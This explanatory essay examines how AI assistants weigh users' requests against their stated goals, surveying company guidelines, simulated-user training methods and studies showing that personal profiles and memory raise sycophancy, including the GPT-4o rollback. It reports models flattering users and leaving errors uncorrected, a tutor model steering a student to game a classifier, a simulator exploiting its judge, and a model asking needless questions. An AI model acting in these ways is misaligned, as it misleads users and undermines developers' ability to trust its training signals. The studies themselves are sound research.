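The assistant has good reason to give the student what they asked for. The homework and the exam are the student's business, and they may know things that the assistant doesn't. Perhaps the homework counts towards the grade, or they have already done five similar questions. Goals also change, and the latest request is usually the most current evidence of what someone wants. The student may have dropped the course since mentioning the exam, and an assistant that relies on stored memories is particularly likely to miss this.

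The assistant also can't tell from a goal like "pass the exam unaided" whether a hint at 11 p.m. will help, so it has to rely on its own theory about learning. If the theory is wrong, the student gets neither the answer they asked for nor help towards their goal. People usually call it paternalism to override a clear request on that basis for the person's own good.

However, the student set the goal. People often make rules for themselves because they expect to want to break them later, and someone who mentions an exam three weeks ahead may be asking the assistant to withhold the solution. Withholding it would be hard to defend if the student had stated no goal and the assistant had merely guessed from a run of homework questions that they ought to be learning.

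Requests are also poor descriptions of what people want, even when no preferences conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The deletion can't reasonably be defended as respect for the user's autonomy.

A version of this problem arises on media platforms. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having two minds, one impulsive and one that looks ahead. The platform in the model is designed to make users better off, but it can observe only their engagement. It can still go wrong, because people can spend a long time on content that they get little value from. Some changes that raise engagement please both minds, but others make the user worse off.

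The same distinction applies to answers. A clearer explanation of the statistics would please the student tonight and help in the exam, while a bare solution might please the student without helping in the exam. The student would probably say "thanks" for either, so a developer who counts satisfied replies would record both as improvements.

The theory is less useful for deciding which mind should prevail. Kleinberg and colleagues judge users' welfare by the mind that looks ahead, which is reasonable for somebody who regrets an evening of scrolling but more debatable for the student. A stated goal is only evidence of a person's considered preference. People state goals partly because they sound good, and some who tell an assistant that they want to master statistics really want to finish the homework and go to bed.

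### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which covers the company's general-access models, lists five things to attend to when helping someone, four of which are relevant to the student's case.

- *Immediate desires* are what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options.
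- *Final goals* are the motives behind the request. A person who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them.
- *Autonomy* covers people's right to decide matters within their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way.
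- *Wellbeing* means giving weight to the person's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

(The fifth, background desiderata, covers unspoken standards, such as not switching to another programming language.)

Anthropic asks for a balance among these and doesn't rank them, but its passage on reliance comes close to the student's case. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it, but makes an exception for someone who has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities. The student has done so, which seems to favour giving a hint at first. If the student insists, the passage on autonomy seems to favour giving the solution, perhaps with a reminder about the exam. This is an interpretation, since Anthropic doesn't work through a case in which the two passages support different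 answers. It also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment where specific instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent. The foundation is "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", as the company is quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another of the five values, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which closely fits the goal of a student who wants to pass an exam alone.

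One of the new examples covers a request that conflicts with a standing goal. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and who later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask one simple question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the order is for cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask.

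A second example involves goals remembered from earlier conversations. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), when someone is comparing job offers, the model may apply a priority they mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets them correct it. For the student, this might mean opening with a hint, mentioning that the exam is the reason, and offering the full solution if the student prefers it. This adds one sentence to the response and addresses most of the worry about outdated goals.

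Both companies therefore take much the same approach, in which the goal shapes the first answer and the user can overrule it. This seems right for a single evening, but less satisfactory if the student overrules the hint every evening for three weeks, since each exception is reasonable but together they defeat the student's goal. The fondant example doesn't cover that case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains more broadly that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

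These documents also describe what the companies are aiming for. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

Training on next messages could widen the gap. Asking about the fondant adds a step between the user and the dessert, and many users will reply with something like "yes, just order it". A model shown that reply in advance would probably skip the question. After enough such replies, training would tend to remove the pause that OpenAI wants, even for users who would have decided against the order. Those users close the app without replying, so they leave no next message to train on.

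## Obtaining goals by simulating users or by asking them

A developer needs to know about the exam to train on the statistics student's goal. Users rarely mention such information unprompted, and the people who provided it for ThoughtTrace were paid. Developers can instead simulate users whose goals they already know, or train the assistant to ask users about their goals.

### Inventing the goal along with the user

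In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play both a user and an assistant, called the Oracle. Before each message, the simulated user updates a written report on its own state, which the Oracle reads before answering. Part of the report changes slowly and covers the user's long-term goal, beliefs, values and circumstances. The rest covers mood, immediate intentions and any conflict between things the user wants. The simulated user also notes in the report whether the Oracle's last answer dealt with its real concern or only the surface of it.

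Each turn has three sampling steps. First, the model updates the state from the persona, the previous state and the conversation so far:

$$s_t \sim \pi_{\text{state}}(p, s_{t-1}, H)$$

It then writes the user's message, using the new state:

$$m_t \sim \pi_{\text{user}}(p, s_t, H)$$

Finally, the Oracle answers with the persona, the state and the whole conversation in its prompt, including the new message:

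$$a_t \sim \pi_{\text{oracle}}(p, s_t, H, m_t)$$

- $p$ is the persona, here a first-person description of the user's life, work and habits.
- $s_t$ is the user's state at turn $t$, and $s_{t-1}$ is the state one turn earlier.
- $m_t$ is the user's message and $a_t$ is the Oracle's answer.
- $H$ is the conversation before the new message.
- $\sim$ means "sampled from".

The next state depends on the Oracle's answer, so a poor answer can lower the user's trust or leave a goal unresolved, which affects what the user types next.

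The Oracle's prompt includes a checklist covering what the user needs right now, how to suit their mood, expertise and way of communicating, and which kinds of personalisation to use. The prompt also instructs the Oracle to consider the user's long-term goal as well as the immediate need, and to be helpful "rather than merely catering to the user's preferences". An Oracle talking to the statistics student would know about the exam and have a reason to consider giving a hint.

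Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models to reproduce the Oracle's answers from only the persona and the conversation. The state is *privileged information*, available to the Oracle when it writes the training answers but not to the model in training. The hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues has a similar structure, with the user's follow-up as the privileged information.

A model trained this way can learn to identify a user's goal only as far as the visible text reveals it. Suppose 70% of simulated users who paste in a homework question have an exam coming up, and the Oracle gives them a hint and everyone else the solution. If nothing in the persona or conversation distinguishes the two groups, the training loss is lowest when the model gives a hint at random 70% of the time. The model then learns how common the goal is without learning to tell which users have it.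 It also sees few examples of asking users about their goals, because the Oracle already knows them and has little reason to ask.

### A conversation with the Oracle

In one of the published dialogues, the user is a 39-year-old engineer who maintains roads and bridges in a remote region. The engineer recalls a first major project with a tight budget, worries about having compromised too much on quality to meet the deadline, and wonders whether that decision was formative.

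The Oracle replies that the experience probably taught the engineer to value quality over deadlines. It suggests passing the lesson on to junior staff, whom the engineer hadn't mentioned, and connects this to the engineer's long-term goal of safety and sustainability. After the Oracle brings up junior staff again in its second answer, the engineer asks how to teach them about quality and safety.

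The Oracle may have used the hidden state to reach the engineer's real goal early, but the simulated user may also just have followed its lead. The persona already mentions mentoring, so the Oracle could have raised it without the hidden state. The answers are also gentler than the checklist seems to require. The engineer has just admitted to possibly cutting corners on public infrastructure, and none of the answers suggests inspecting it.

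### What the trained models gained

Wang and colleagues trained three open-weight models. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

| Model | Following preferences (PrefEval) | Beliefs (ToMi) | Beliefs (BigToM) | Actions (BigToM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4 → 56.8 | 80.5 → 82.3 | 31.0 → 44.0 | 23.5 → 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 70.6 | 18.5 → 43.3 | 39.5 → 57.3 |
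| OLMo-3-7B | 52.5 → 79.1 | 78.1 → 80.3 | 30.2 → 22.0 | 59.2 → 52.2 |

PrefEval tests whether an answer respects a preference that the user stated or implied earlier. The other tests use short stories in which characters know different things, and the model has to work out what a character believes or will do next.

Preference-following improved by 26.6 to 40.9 points. Qwen and Llama also improved on every story test, but OLMo fell by 8.2 points on BigToM's belief questions and 7.0 on its action questions. The researchers don't know why, but OLMo's results show that a model can get much better at following preferences while getting worse at working out what people think. None of these tests measures whether an answer helped with a long-term goal.

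The improvement in preference-following came from the Oracle's dialogues. The training set also contained question-and-answer items, some in the same format as the tests. But Llama scored 66.0 on PrefEval after training on the dialogues alone and only 22.7 after training on the question-and-answer items alone. Copying GPT-4o-mini's usual way of answering can't explain the gain either, because GPT-4o-mini scored 21.1.

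It is much less clear that the hidden state mattered. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which would be to train a model on answers from an assistant that had the persona and the checklist but not the state. The "Profile-only Oracle" ablation doesn't test this, because it measures how well the simulated user's messages reflect the persona. Those messages scored 3.28 out of 5 after 20 turns, compared with 3.40 for the full system. The trained models could see the persona, so they may have just learned to use whatever they are told about a user, which would be enough to do well on PrefEval.

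### Rewarding the outcome of a conversation

Developers can also use a simulated user's goal to score the assistant's own answers, without an Oracle to imitate. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, gave GPT-4o-mini a goal, such as producing a particular article or solving a maths problem, and had it work with an assistant that couldn't see the goal. To score an answer, they simulated the next few turns and looked at how the conversation turned out:

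$$\text{MR}(a \mid H, g) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[R^*(H, a, f \mid g)\big]$$

- $\text{MR}$ is the multiturn-aware reward.
- $H$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, and $a$ is the assistant's answer.
- $g$ is the user's goal.
- $f$ is a simulated continuation, and $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the average over several of them.
- $R^*$ is the score for the whole conversation. It combines success at the task, a penalty for length, and a language-model judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

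In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama-3.1-8B immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. The trained version first asks about details such as which tokeniser to use. A reward for immediate helpfulness is higher for the first response because it looks more complete, while the multiturn reward is higher for the questions, especially when the simulation runs two or three turns ahead, because they lead to the right function.

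Training improved results on all three tasks by an average of 18.5%, but that figure is relative and the absolute gains were small. Training Llama with DPO on live simulations raised maths accuracy from 12.5% to 16.5%, the coding pass rate from 11% to 13%, and word overlap with the target document from 35.0 to 36.8, compared with an untrained Llama prompted to ask questions.

The results with real people are more encouraging. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with an assistant. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time participants took by 10.4%.

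However, the trained model asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate benchmark, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from about 10%. One participant complained of having to repeat information.

This is closer to training on goals than any method that learns from follow-ups, because the user's next message matters only as a step towards the outcome. But the developer must be able to score that outcome by the end of the simulation. If the statistics student's simulated goal is to finish the homework, giving the solution at once will score higher than giving a hint, because it is both successful and short. To make the hint score higher, the developer would have to simulate the exam too.

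### Rewarding curiosity about the user

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, added a reward for finding out what kind of person the assistant is talking to. They trained a teacher on simulated students who preferred either hands-on activities or lectures and stories. After each exchange, a separate model, Gemma 7B, read the conversation and estimated the probability of each type. In the simplest version, the teacher earned the increase in the probability of the correct type:

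$$r_t = p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$$

Here $u^*$ is the student's true type, and $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ are the estimates before and after the exchange. If the teacher's first question raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, the teacher earns 0.4 and can earn at most 0.1 more in total. The researchers also tried rewarding how far the estimate was above chance on each turn. With that reward, the teacher would earn 0.4 on every turn that the estimate stayed at 0.9, and it learned to prolong conversations.

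A Gemini model judged the teacher rewarded for increases in the probability to be more personalised than one trained without the curiosity reward in 75% of comparisons, but preferred the overall quality of its conversations in only 40%. Rewarding increases in the logarithm of the probability instead raised the win rate for quality to 57.5%, while the win rate for personalisation was almost the same, at 74%.

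Another version rewarded Gemma's certainty, whether or not Gemma was right. In one conversation, the teacher insisted on hands-on activities even though the student had said they preferred stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the teacher was trying to get the classifier to assign the student to a particular type. Nobody can check a profile against a real user's true type, so a company that rewarded its assistant for confident user profiles could encourage the same behaviour.

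Even when the classifier is right, it has inferred a trait of the user rather than a goal. For example, a student who likes stories may want to pass an exam unaided or just finish tonight's homework.

### Learning which questions to ask

Asking takes up the user's time, so a question is worth asking only if the reply is likely to improve the answer enough. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, express this as the value of a question $q$:

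$$V(q \mid H) = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid H, q, o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid H]$$

$U(a)$ is how much answer $a$ is worth to the user, $o$ is the user's reply to the question, and $H$ is the conversation so far. The first term is the expected value of the best answer after hearing the reply, and the second is the expected value of the best answer without asking.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) the assistant estimates that the student is equally likely to want a hint or a solution. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.2. If the assistant doesn't ask, either choice has an expected value of 0.6. If it asks and the student answers truthfully, the expected value rises to 1, so the question is worth 0.4. If the assistant's estimate were 95% for one option, the question would be worth only 0.04, and the student might reasonably find it annoying.

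To train an assistant on this idea, the researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A simulated user had the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, then wrote its own description and earned a reward equal to the share of hidden details it recovered.

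In simulation, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, compared with 27.7% for the original. When neither could ask questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

The researchers then tested the models on 76 people. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 of the assistant's questions, stopping when they wanted. Each person used both models.

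| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

(The gains measure how much closer the final description or image came to the original than the participant's first request did. Similarity has a maximum of 1.)

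Participants got about twice the improvement from fewer questions and in less time, although they read and wrote more. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had communicated enough. People may also have stopped because the longer questions were tiring, but the study didn't measure satisfaction or mental effort.

In simulations where the trained model could decide when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. Training on simulated users who ran out of patience didn't help, even when the test users were also impatient.

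The task was also easier than finding out most people's goals, because participants had the target in front of them. Someone who is less sure what they want may find it easier to react to a draft, which is how Collaborative Theory of Mind handled most coding tasks. The questions were about what should be in the image, not what the user wanted it for.

### Keeping several possible goals in mind

After a question or two, an assistant may still be unsure what the user wants. GOOD, a method first presented in 2024, handles this by keeping a list of possible goals in plain language, with a probability for each. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, update the list with Bayes' rule after each user message $u$:

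$$P(g \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{\hat g} P(u \mid \hat g)\,P(\hat g)}$$

$P(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ before the message, and the sum covers every goal on the list. The method estimates $P(u \mid g)$ by having a language model role-play someone with that goal and measuring how likely the model is to produce the user's actual words.

The list also contains an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model role-plays a person without any particular goal. Suppose the list contains "I want cocoa", "I want noodles" and the unspecified goal, all equally likely, and the user asks for something sweet. If the three role-played users would make this request with probabilities of 3%, 0.1% and 1%, the probability of cocoa rises to 73%. If the user instead asks for something refreshing, neither cocoa nor noodles fits, so the unspecified goal may become the most likely. When that happens,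 a model suggests new goals for the list.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on simulated users who wanted help with grocery shopping or household tasks. GOOD did better than a version that had a list of goals but asked a model to pick the most likely one. But human raters found no significant advantage over a version that had no list and worked directly from the conversation.

A written list could still be useful because users could confirm or correct the assistant's best guess, turning an inferred goal into a stated one. The researchers didn't test this, and a user's answer might need updating if their goals change over the following months.

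### Simulated users are poor stand-ins for people

All these methods use language models to play users, and there is good evidence that the models don't do it very well. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer-service tasks. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

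*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users varied less than the real ones and were more cooperative. They gave more information up front and objected less when things went wrong. They also often rated the agents more favourably than people did.

An assistant trained on such users gets little practice with people who explain themselves badly or lose their temper. Mind2Dialogue is especially prone to this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote the users' thoughts, their messages and the Oracle's answers. Nobody has tested the trained models on real users over long conversations. The simulated users also have a long-term goal written down in a report, whereas real people may not have worked theirs out.

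One reply is that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate to be useful for training, as long as what the assistant learns also works with people. It did in both CollabLLM and the study of clarifying questions, which is the best evidence in favour of simulation. But the simulated users in the clarifying-question study answered every question, while real participants stopped when they had had enough, and they stopped sooner with the trained assistant than with the original.

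Researchers are also building better user simulators. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to generate a user's underlying states, such as stance and emotions, before writing the user's reply. A judge scores each state for consistency with what the real person wrote. The person's true states remain unknown, so ThoughtTrace's notes could be a useful check on the generated ones.

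Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward a simulator for being hard to tell apart from a particular person. A language-model judge reads the person's earlier messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is:

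$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A score of 4, meaning the judge can't tell, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn about 0.67. The researchers capped the reward because a reply that seems much more human than a real person's has probably exploited a weakness in the judge, as happened in their early experiments.

They then asked people to pick the real reply. In chat conversations, participants chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulator trained to match the content of the real reply. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 52%, a difference well within chance. (The content-matching reward came from HumanLM, but without its training on underlying states, so this wasn't a test of the full method.)

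Simulated programmers can be convincing too. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared 156 pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of judgments. They may have been guessing, since guessing would give about 50%.

These results answer only part of the objection. A simulator can produce users who are each believable but too similar as a group, and annotators wouldn't notice this by judging individual pairs. A believable message can also differ completely from what the person would have typed. In one test on chat conversations, a simulator trained with the Turing reward scored only 4.7% for similarity to the content of the real messages.

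For training an assistant, it matters more whether the simulated user has realistic goals and reacts realistically when an answer fails to serve them. Wang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their simulators can make assistants better at meeting users' goals. Researchers could do this by training one copy of an assistant with an ordinary simulator and another with a Turing-trained one, then having real people use both.

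## How inferred preferences produce sycophancy

Suppose the statistics student says they finally understand p-values, and explains that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. This is a common mistake. A p-value is the chance of getting data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. The assistant's stored profile describes the student as anxious and fond of encouragement. The assistant could use the profile to word a correction kindly, or it could congratulate the student and leave the mistake uncorrected before the exam.

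Several research groups have tested models in situations like this and mostly found that information about the user makes the models more sycophantic. Their estimates of the increase range from almost nothing to more than 60 points on a 100-point scale.

### When agreement is a mistake

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, meaning that the model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Counting all agreement would be a poor test because users are often right.

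Their grader, a language model, labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable (such as a personal experience). It also sorts the answer into one of seven types, from a strong challenge (scored 0 for agreeableness) to explicit validation (scored 6). An answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Praising the student's effort and skipping over the definition would therefore probably count, even though the assistant never said the definition was right.

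The grader agreed with the majority of three of the researchers on 92.0% of 299 answers, and with an expert panel on 92.9% of another 99. The three researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on labels, so outsiders might agree with the grader less often.

The team ran most of their tests on SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages they generated to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular synthetic persona. Some personas signal that they are open to disagreement, and others signal that they are not. Given no other information about the persona, 14 models agreed inappropriately with 14.0% of the most open personas and 34.2% of the least open.

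### Preference data

A popular explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and that models learn this from preference pairs. To check, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the answers in three public datasets of human preferences and calculated a gap for each:

$$\text{gap} = P\big(s(y_w) > s(y_l)\big) - P\big(s(y_w) < s(y_l)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the agreeableness score, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the better and worse answers, as in the DPO loss. A positive gap means people tended to choose the more agreeable answer.

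| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

These gaps are modest, and some of the preference is harmless. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the gap was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena, which suggests only that people like having their correct claims confirmed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

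Chatbot Arena's results are less reassuring than the overall figures suggest. On invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, its gap was +23.4 points, the largest the paper highlights, compared with +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The difference may come from who judges the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users comparing answers to their own messages. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only had to imagine that they had written the request, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Training on users' follow-ups or reactions is much like training on Chatbot Arena votes, because the person who made the doubtful claim also judges the answer.

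The researchers didn't train any models on these datasets, so the gaps don't show how sycophantic the resulting models would be. They also point out that a dataset full of warranted agreement could still teach a model that agreeing with users is rewarded, whether or not the agreement is warranted.

### Judging rubrics

When a language model judges answers, the developer has to tell it what a good answer looks like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant instructions can accidentally encourage sycophancy. From 3,602 values that models express in real conversations, they picked 20 that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite.

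The request to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics came close to requiring it. The one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The team trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric for 1,000 steps using GRPO, which CToM also used. Copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for copies trained on the opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. The emphasised copies had the higher rate for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, and showed no sign of levelling off.

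This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not much evidence of how common it is. The researchers chose the values to maximise the effect, and when they tried 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions. A model trained with a neutral judge also agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so the rubrics accounted for only a small part of the problem.

Several methods in earlier sections ask a model to judge whether an answer suits a particular persona. The judge could easily treat "suits this user" as "agrees with this user", but nobody has tested whether this happens with persona rubrics.

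### Information about the user

The prompt had the largest effect in the study. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same SycoDrift messages, varying the text before each message. A matching profile is a one-paragraph description of the persona the message was written for.

| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
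| Matching profile, then 32,000 tokens of the persona's conversation | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding alone | −1.45 |

The matching profile made every model more sycophantic, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another persona's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the profile's content.

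Conversation, by contrast, raised inappropriate agreement even when it came from a different persona, whose preferences were no guide to the current user's. Some of the increase therefore can't come from learning what the current user likes. Perhaps a long personal chat puts a model into a friendlier style, which it then continues with the next user.

These users were all synthetic, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real ones in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students sent their everyday questions to a study chatbot, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with or without a student's history in the prompt. They adapted the conflicts from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person describing a dispute was in the wrong, and chose only cases where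 the voters decided that the person was. An answer counted as sycophantic if it neither said nor suggested that the person had done anything wrong.

A memory profile condensed from the student's chats raised sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The raw chats had much smaller effects on the first three models (12%, 2% and 4%), although they contained everything in the profile and more. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the facts about the student.

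Their second experiment tested inferred preferences more directly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained political topics with and without a student's chats in the prompt, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the chats made no significant difference on average. But when a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched their views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

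### Irrelevant details and missing options

Sycophancy is one of three risks that *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* examines with PRISK, a test framework covering 13 models. The others are irrelevant personalisation, such as bringing a user's health or job into a maths problem, and preference narrowing, which means leaving out options that would have been useful. Each measure runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. Adding both a user profile and retrieved memories lowered the average scores as follows:

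| Risk | No personal information | Profile and memories | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalisation | 100.0 | 54.0 | 45.9 |
| Preference narrowing | 81.3 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
| Sycophancy | 86.9 | 25.3 | 61.7 |

To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 50 personas with 100 open-ended requests for advice. They pooled all the options a model suggested for each request and marked which ones would be useful to each persona. They generated each answer 20 times and checked how many of the useful options appeared. The omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health, and tended to follow social stereotypes.

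Narrowing is harder for users to notice than flattery. The student can look up the definition of a p-value, but someone who asks for career ideas cannot tell which ones the assistant left out because of their age.

The profile caused most of the harm on all three measures. To confirm that models were following the user's stated preference in particular, the researchers reversed it, so that someone who had favoured A now favoured B. The answer also switched in 94.8% of cases.

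*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with several memory systems on 1,700 items covering irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. Scores fell by between 26.2% and 61.1% compared with the same models without memory. To explain the drop, the paper reports that the memory systems kept retrieving entries even when the question had nothing to do with them, and that the models then paid more than twice as much attention to those entries as to the question, after adjusting for length. Elaborate systems that built a profile of the user mostly did worse than simple retrieval of past messages.

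### Why the estimates differ so much

These results look inconsistent partly because the percentages mean different things. Jain and colleagues used a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome, so their 45% is a rise of 45 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 30% of answers without any context, so a memory profile raised the rate to roughly 75%, two and a half times as high. The PRISK figures are also percentage points, although the paper calls them percentages. Its 61.7-point drop in the sycophancy score is a relative drop of about 71%.

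The OP-Bench figures are relative drops. With simple retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's overall score fell 27 points, from 83.1 to 56.0, which Hu and colleagues report as a 32.7% drop. Sycophancy makes up a third of that score, so the headline range doesn't measure sycophancy alone.

The judges also measured different things. PRISK's judge compared each personalised answer with a general one and scored how far it had drifted towards the user's preferences, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each step is worth 25 points, and an answer can drift without endorsing anything false. The SycoDrift grader checks only whether the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. This difference matters for the Claude results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 49.0 to 1.2 on PRISK's sycophancy score when given a profile, while Claude 4.6 Opus barely changed on SycoDrift.

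Synthetic users don't easily explain the remaining differences, because the study with real students found larger effects than SycoDrift did. The student study's questions may be a better explanation. All ten ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", which invites reassurance, and answers were limited to 75 words, which leaves little room for tact. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise. None of these studies estimates how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that theirs doesn't.

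### Training on users' approval

OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over the training of an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and started withdrawing the update the next day.

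The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence at the time of a broad effect.

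OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from the effects of the other changes.

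In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may not be enough, because a user can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

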